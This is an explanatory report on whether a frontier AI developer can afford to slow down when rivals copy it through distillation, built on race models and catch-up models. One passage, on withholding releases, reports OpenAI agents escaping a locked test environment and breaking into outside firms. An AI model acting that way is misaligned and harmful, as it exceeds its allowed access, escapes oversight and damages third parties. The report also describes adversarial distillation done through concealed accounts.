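# Whether a leading AI developer can afford to slow down when rivals can copy it cheaply

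## The two arguments and the terms they use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability that any developer has reached. Only a few companies build these models. In 2026 the leaders are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow some months behind. Developers train a frontier model first on enormous amounts of text, then on worked examples, human judgements and practice problems. This training runs on large stocks of specialised chips, which the field calls compute.

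Some of the people who build these models think they may soon need more time to make them safe. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development across the industry. They said no company slows down by itself because every company and every country faces intense pressure not to be the first to do so.

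How much that pressure should count depends a good deal on how rivals keep up. If they do so by copying, some people say that a leader cannot risk slowing down at all, because copying makes every lead short. Others say that a leader can slow down more safely than it thinks, because copiers need something new to copy.

### How rivals copy a frontier model

The main technique is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The method itself is legitimate, and frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. Adversarial distillation means distilling someone else's model against its terms of use, usually at large scale and through concealed accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really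 matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's complaint that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost".

Suppose a developer wants to build the first model that solves difficult programming problems. It has to try many training methods, pay for the compute behind the ones that fail, and assemble a large stock of problems with good solutions. A rival who can query the finished model avoids most of this expense by sending it problems, collecting the answers and training a student model to produce similar ones. The rival still needs a decent model to start from, capable engineers and chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, concedes that effective distillation requires some minimum amount of compute.

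Diffusion means all the ways a leader's progress helps followers. These include model outputs, published papers, staff who change employers, and simply knowing that something is possible. For example, Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

Followers can also improve without a teacher. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a follower with enough compute can run the process alone, provided the model succeeds often enough at the start to learn from its successes. The more a follower can improve through RLVR, the less a pause by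 the leader will hold it back.

### How to measure a lead

Measuring how far ahead a developer is requires a common scale. This report most often uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number so that models from different years can be compared. The calendar lag is the time since the leading model had the score that the follower's best model has today.

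*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt completely and still be ahead. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because it had been moving quickly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. These numbers are illustrative inputs, not measurements, but they show how much the two quantities can differ. The most important factor is the follower's homegrown share, the part of its speed that would remain if it could learn nothing more from the leader. If that share is 100%, a halted leader gets no time beyond the calendar lag.

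Outside testers can score only the models they can access. The public frontier, meaning the strongest capability that outsiders can use and query, can trail what the leader has internally. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A lag between public models may therefore understate the leader's real advantage, or overstate it if the follower is the one withholding a stronger model.

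"Slowing down" can mean either a pause, which stops capability development for a time, or pacing, which slows development so that safety work keeps up. Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many signatures partly because it referred to pacing, avoided words like "pause" and "shutdown", and called for the ability to slow down later rather than a slowdown now.

### The argument against slowing down

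Spelled out, the case against a slowdown has five premises:

1. Copying a leader's results is cheap and fast.
2. Leads are therefore short.
3. Safety testing or a pause uses up lead time.
4. Followers will not stop while the leader does.
5. A follower in front would be worse than a leader who moves too fast.

Politicians rarely state all five. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a very short version on 15 September 2026, when he told reporters that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has stated more of them. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he suggested that nothing else would matter if China pulled away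 (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later he told Congress that Chinese firms copy closed American models by distilling them (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

The view is older than that autumn, and politicians in both parties have expressed it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the website Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in order to attack them. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-mediated AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match what people want. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

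Johnson and Bessent object to the government ordering a slowdown or taking over responsibility for the risk, but not to companies slowing down voluntarily. Johnson said in the same remarks that companies wanting to slow down should do so. Bessent said of the AI companies, "They can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This position is hard to reconcile with the five premises. If a slowdown hands the lead to China, it should do so whether Congress or a chief executive decides on it. Perhaps they think that if one company slows down, the other American companies will keep going, so the country will keep its lead and only that company will lose.

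Anthropic, which builds frontier models and has a commercial interest in holding off Chinese rivals, states the premises most fully in the *2028* paper. *2028* argues that Chinese developers reach near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost, and puts the American lead at several months or more. With rivals that close behind, Anthropic expects developers to release models without prudent testing and governments to be reluctant to regulate. It counts a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome, partly because AI could automate repression and partly because Chinese laboratories have weaker safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results.

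Yet Anthropic does not rule out slowing down. The paper recommends tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which Anthropic thinks might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on companies to slow the pace. These positions are compatible, because someone who believes that lead time is scarce and valuable can either refuse to give up any of it or try to gain more so that there is some to give up.

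The premise that followers will not stop is a forecast about other people's choices, and each side makes it about the other. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua, who doubts that any American company will really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Official contacts have changed these expectations only slightly, and the measures planned do not commit anyone to slow down. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November Bessent was describing a planned US–China dialogue on superintelligence, with shared practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

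Some objections to a slowdown don't depend on copying. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan would hurt America in the race to superintelligence and in the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Showing that Chinese developers depend on American models would answer only part of that objection.

### The argument that followers would slow down too

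The reply is that cheap copying is a reason the leader can slow down. Followers advance largely by drawing on the leader's released models, so if the leader pauses and releases nothing new, they slow down too.

The July 2026 essay *America First* starts from a tension between two popular claims, sometimes made by the same people. One is that China will overtake the United States if America slows down, and the other is that Chinese models improve by borrowing from public American ones. If Chinese progress does track American releases, a slowdown in America alone might slow the whole field, without a treaty. Chinese developers might be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead.

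The essay acknowledges that its evidence is thin and calls the whole line of thought speculation. The evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what lay behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The essay also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones now use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only copy. It proposes that someone measure what proportion of any non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. This is close to measuring the homegrown share, and without that figure the argument is only "plausible".

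Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

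This is good evidence that a leader's release can speed followers up, but weaker evidence that a leader's pause would slow them down. On this account, DeepSeek mainly learned from o1 that the approach worked, and a later pause could not have undone that. If OpenAI had stopped all research the day after releasing o1, R1 would probably have appeared anyway. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate instead of having to follow. A pause would deprive followers of further hints, but how soon that slowed them would depend on how much progress they could still make with what they had already learned.

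They also acknowledge that some technologies hardly leak. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and skills that nobody can get by reading a paper. To the extent that frontier AI depends on compute in the same way, copying helps followers less. A pause would then do less to slow them, but the leader would also have a longer lead than the case against slowing down assumes.

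### Three distinctions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together things that are separate.

Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because once the follower draws level it has nothing left to copy. In Gan's model, diffusion stops at parity and the follower then relies on its own research alone, which in the main scenario runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace for the same capability and date. That is enough to pass a leader who stays halted indefinitely, but not one who restarts in time and then moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. This matters for the premise that a follower in front would be worse, because copying alone does not put a follower in front. It is less reassuring to those who, like Anthropic, fear a neck-and-neck race, since the follower only has to draw close to create one.

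**A developer can withhold a release without stopping research.** It can test a finished model privately for months while it works on the successor. The delay loses revenue but need not shrink the developer's capability lead, so the premise that safety testing uses up lead time is true of only some kinds of testing. This distinction also affects the reply's claim that a pause cuts off new material, because keeping models private would already deprive followers of outputs to train on. *America First* emphasizes this possibility, describing a scenario in which American companies slow their public releases but preserve their lead by continuing development internally.

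Withholding a model from the public may not provide the safety that people want the extra time for. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worry about automated AI research, which happens inside the laboratory whether or not the model is released. The incident that alarmed many people that month also began internally, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding a model also doesn't stop spies or departing staff from taking what the company hasn't released.

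A **near-peer rival** is weeks behind the leader, does its own frontier research and does not depend on copying. The reply starts from the premise that followers draw on the leader's released models. Where that premise is false, a pause slows only the leader, which loses its place in roughly the time the calendar lag suggests. The catch-up time also depends on compute, falling from 12 months to 4.4 when Gan gives the follower the same compute as the leader but keeps it six months behind.

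An American AI company's nearest rivals are other American companies, though American politicians talk almost entirely about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position in July 2026. Everyone may be safer if they all slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Cutting off Chinese distillation would not change that for Anthropic or OpenAI. *America First* assumes that the American laboratories coordinate. If its argument is right, it shows that the United States could slow down alone, but leaves open whether one company could.

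## Race theory and when a leader chooses to slow down

Researchers have used game theory to study what happens to a company that slows down alone. They specify each developer's goals and options, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. These models can show which combinations of danger, profit and distrust would leave a developer worse off for slowing down, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

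### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

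Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster without any benefit. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity (e) both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because differences in ability then decide the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

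Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

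Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it slightly when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

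When every team knows all the capabilities, how safe the leader can afford to be depends partly on Δ, its capability lead over the second-best team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader's safety can equal its lead if e = 1, and it needs only half that lead for the same safety if e = 0.5.

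This supports the first three premises of the argument against slowing down, because if copying keeps Δ small, the leader has little room for caution. But that room also depends on how much the follower minds losing, which the premises leave out. A leader with a short lead over a fairly friendly rival may have as much room for caution as one with a long lead over an enemy.

The main limitation is that every team chooses only once, whereas most proposals for slowing down involve pausing, seeing what the others do and starting again.

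### Racing and pacing over time

In September, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) used a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Firms in the model can change speed at any moment.

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance per unit of time) stays constant or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the hazard still lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster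 permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_j is its rival's capability. One more unit of its own capability multiplies its profit by e^α, and one more unit of its rival's multiplies it by e^(−β). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r and ignore any harm to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that counted this harm would find it easier to hold back.

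Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold, and suppose that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both advance at speed g forever, they stay on the threshold and never run any risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so the discounted total, for each unit of today's profit, is

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β. But a firm collects a future profit only if it survives that long, so the hazard works like extra discounting, and the total is

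1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.4 and r = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Racing is worth 1/0.2 = 5 if the hazard is 0.1 and 1/0.4 = 2.5 if the hazard is 0.3. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.2. At a hazard of 0.1, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster, after ten units of time on average, but both firms still prefer it to pacing because most of the profit they care about comes early.

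Whether firms pace depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The second requires a value for α, so let α = 1 and β = 0.6. With g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.5.

- Below 0.2, pacing cannot last. No firm can go faster than speed 1, so a firm that races is never behind, and it can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does. That value is higher than the value of pacing.
- Between 0.2 and 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race.
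- Above 0.5, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader at the threshold would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never slows down.

When the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because a rival's progress costs a firm money. Neither of the lower two regions is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Below 0.2, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and everyone else loses. Between the cutoffs, a firm wants to pace as long as it expects its rival to pace too.

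Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the first cutoff to 0.1, because firms that keep to the threshold can then grow faster. But it doesn't guarantee pacing. In the version of the model where the hazard rises in proportion to distance, a racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### What a leader gives up

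The discussion so far has assumed that the firms are level. If one is ahead, then in the pacing equilibrium the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves with it while the follower closes the rest of the gap. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both pace.

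The leader may choose to slow down immediately (a distance of zero) or never (an infinite distance). If the hazard is constant, one of these is always best, because any gain from letting the rival catch up is largest when the leader slows down at once. If the hazard is rising, the leader sometimes does best to keep racing for a while before slowing down. If safety is too far behind, the leader never slows down, because it would lose a lot of growth during a long wait while the existing danger continued.

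The fourth premise of the argument against slowing down was that followers will not stop while the leader does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower never stops while it is behind and the leader loses its whole lead, but slowing down can still be the leader's better choice. That depends on what the follower does after it catches up. In one example, the leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, against the follower's 0.10. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down at once. If the follower will keep racing, a profit-maximizing leader races immediately, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it, only 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get from slowing down until the firms are level.

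A leader that fears near-parity for reasons beyond lost profit, as Anthropic does with Chinese developers, might not accept this bargain, because losing the lead would harm it more than the profit formula accounts for.

The model cannot test the argument that followers would slow down too, because neither firm learns from the other. The follower's top speed is 1 whether the leader is racing or standing still, which amounts to a homegrown share of 100%. This reasonably describes a near-peer rival, but it probably understates how long a paused leader would stay ahead of a follower that depends on copying. Estimating by how much requires a model in which the follower learns from the leader.

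### Hidden progress and distrust

A firm can slow down on the condition that its rival does too only if it can see what the rival is doing. In an extension of the model, each firm's internal work becomes visible only after a delay L, which is also when it starts to bring in profit and create danger. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

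In the middle region, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With α = 1, β = 0.6 and the other numbers as before, the formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.25, 1.2 at 0.3 and 2.9 at 0.4. At a hazard of 0.5 or more, any delay is tolerable. If the delay is too long, each firm gains by cheating while the other paces, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

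Keeping models private may slow followers, but it also makes it harder for near-peer rivals to check that the developer is pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could reveal internal progress before release. Rivals could then see that progress without querying the model.

Information helps here, but it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, so they can use the information only to decide when to gamble. Here a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still respond, and the prospect of a response deters both firms from cheating.

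Even good information may not be enough if firms distrust each other, as the same economists had shown in July in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop too. The race can't go beyond the second point because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and will then have every reason to stop as well.

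News that arrives late can remove the upper limit. In the paper's numerical example, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping while the rival never finds out about 0.7. Because so much depends on the rival finding out, even slow news is worth waiting for, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. These values are illustrative and assume a very high hazard, at which a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, so they can't be used to estimate how many months real laboratories could wait.

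Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even if both are willing to stop. At intermediate trust, they may stop together or race forever. At high trust, two firms that are willing to stop become increasingly unlikely to race forever. Ma Jihua doubts that any American company will really slow down, and a belief like that could keep a race going even if it were false.

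At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that expects to find out quickly may prefer to keep going until it has proof, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In the same example, suppose a firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Stopping together works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, stopping together fails, and it isn't yet worthwhile to stop first and wait for the rival to follow. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. A little more transparency could therefore be worse than none, though a lot more would help.

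This model is a poor match for a temporary pause because it treats stopping as permanent. Its other important assumption is that stopping removes the danger. If the danger persists afterwards, a firm's only reason to stop is the extra danger from going further. A higher background risk then prolongs the race, because a firm that expects to lose everything anyway has little left to protect.

### Putting dates and probabilities on a race

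The units of time in these models don't correspond to months or years. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to build a model whose units do. Three laboratories go through a takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous, so a slower takeoff is safer in the main scenario. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

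Gan models a race in which laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 50% is Gan's assumption, and the other two figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's model, a common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint profit would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. That rule would nearly halt capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of compute. A rule that could delay the finish by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

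The gap arises because each laboratory considers only its own risk and reward when deciding whether to delay another month. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own slowing would remove, because the other two thirds would have fallen on its rivals. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because one of the three laboratories will win the prize at any pace.

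If one laboratory slows down alone by adopting the 0.06% research share, the other two slow down a little, from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But the cautious laboratory's chance of winning the prize, by Gan's formula for the contest, falls from one in three to about 1%. If it cut its research share only to 5%, its chance of winning would be about 14% and the risk of catastrophe would be 65%.

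More rivals would make the race shorter and catastrophe more likely. Two racing laboratories would take nearly 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put everything they could into research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

Gan attributes most of the racing to the prize, but this conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, and 39% if it is done after making each laboratory count all the harm it causes. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those shares fall to 69% and 20%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it.

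If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the laboratories won't choose that speed however strong or weak the contest is, because impatience alone would make them go faster. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher number, though not obviously one as high as 75%.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In the model, laboratories partly offset such measures by racing harder. If all three laboratories raised their spending on safety from 5% to 25% of compute, they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

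In the model, publishing every finding at once would discourage laboratories from racing. None could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But this result depends on complete and immediate sharing. Copying takes time, so the original developer keeps a head start and some of the prize. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the laboratories published.

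### Paying people to race

All of these models assume that developers calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each player ran a company and raced against one other player. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied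 split the prize.

Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but there was almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

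The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round game with a maximum setback risk of 90%, one Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. That move carried a 10% risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Taking a small risk to get ahead raised expected earnings in every group.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to match their opponents' last move. In the full statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the type of model they had specified in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

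The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out how the player began the game. After a player's own Unsafe move, being further ahead instead goes with slightly more Unsafe play.

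Paid players are only a limited stand-in for laboratories. They risked a few pounds in a twenty-minute session against an anonymous stranger, with no board, regulator or reputation to worry about, and they could not negotiate or pause. Most importantly, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it. In the models above, a selfish firm may hold back because a disaster would ruin everyone, itself included.

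The matching still matters to whether pacing could work, because pacing depends on rivals responding to each other. People who answer Unsafe with Unsafe can keep a race going long after it stops being in their interest. But the same players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe, which is the response a leader who slows down first would be counting on.

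## Models of copying and how long a leader could halt

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can advance at the same top speed whether or not the leader is moving. Growth economists have long used a model in which the follower's speed depends on the leader's progress. In 1966 Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country behind the technological frontier advances partly by innovating and partly by adopting what the leading country already knows, and that adoption goes faster the further behind the country is. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, show that in such a model, when the leader, which they call the "locomotive", pulls away, the follower has more to adopt and speeds up until it is growing as fast as the leader from a fixed distance behind.

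They also test a version in which adoption gets harder when the leader is very far ahead, and data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit that version better. They estimate that 27 of the countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of those fell further behind. An AI developer with too few chips or engineers might likewise be unable to use what a distant leader releases. A follower only months behind is unlikely to have this problem.

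### A follower that researches and copies

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives an AI follower the same two sources of progress. The leader and the follower each have a capability level, and the follower's speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion. In the main scenario δ is about 10.6% a month, so diffusion alone would close about a tenth of the gap in the first month and about a tenth of the remaining gap each month after that. Diffusion stops once the follower catches up, while the follower's own research speeds up as it acquires more compute and its models become more useful for research.

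The follower starts at the leader's position and speed from six months earlier. Diffusion supplies 81% of that speed, and the follower's own work supplies the other 19% or so.

The assumption that this follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan assumed a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, then solved for the amount of diffusion that would produce both. Because the diffusion estimate was derived from those figures, citing it as evidence that Chinese developers depend on copying, or that catching up would take a year, would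 be circular.

The answer is also sensitive to the lag. In a simplified version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a homegrown share of 6% if the lag is four months, 20% if it is six and 42% if it is eight.

In the paper, a catch-up time of a year requires the follower's own research to be worth only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which gives a rough way to check the estimate. If Chinese developers can do better than that without American help, an American leader that halted would have less than a year before they caught up.

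### A worked example

A simpler model shows how much depends on the homegrown share. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. It measures capability in months of the leader's full-speed progress, so the leader moves at speed 1. The follower moves at speed h + k × gap, where h is its homegrown share and k is the rate at which it copies.

If the gap is steady at G months, the follower must also be moving at speed 1, so kG = 1 − h. Now the leader halts. The gap at first shrinks by one month per month, but there is less and less to copy, and the follower's speed falls towards h. Adding up the time it takes to cross each bit of the gap gives a catch-up time of

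T = G × ln(1/h) / (1 − h).

As h approaches 1, this approaches G, the calendar lag. With G = 6 months, the results are:

| Homegrown share (h) | Months until the follower catches up | Gap left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 | never | 2.2 |

The catch-up time varies enormously, but the gap left after six months hardly varies once h is 0.5 or less. Even a follower that can only copy would go from six months behind to about two months behind in that time, and to less than one month behind after a year. It would never fully catch up, but a leader that needs a clear margin, not just first place, would have lost most of that margin.

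The formula also treats h as fixed, but there is good reason to doubt that it would stay fixed. Benhabib and Spiegel consider a country that can assign its skilled people to either imitation or innovation. In the simplest version, it should assign them all to imitation while the gap is wide, then switch them all to innovation once the gap is narrow enough. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, similarly describe some countries becoming technology leaders while others free-ride on them. A follower whose staff could innovate may therefore still copy a great deal because copying is the best use of its staff.

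Suppose a follower with h = 0.2 could reach a speed of 0.5 by moving everyone from copying to research. After the leader halted, the follower would keep copying for about five months, until the gap was down to 2.25 months and research became the faster option. It would then switch and close the remaining gap at 0.5. It would catch up in 9.7 months instead of 12.1, so an estimate based on a homegrown share measured while the leader is running may overstate how long a halted leader would stay ahead.

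### If copying doesn't slow down

In both models, copying slows as the gap narrows, but this may not happen in practice. Perhaps a follower needs about six months to collect a released model's outputs, train on them and launch its own product, whether the release is new or old. In that case it would keep moving at speed 1 until it matched the leader's last release. It would reach parity six months after the halt, whatever the value of h, and only then slow to speed h.

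After a 12-month halt, this follower would be ahead by 1.2 months if h = 0.2 and by three months if h = 0.5. If the leader then restarted at its old speed, it would retake first place in 1.5 months if h = 0.2 and in six months if h = 0.5, even without copying the follower. If h = 1, the leader would stay six months behind.

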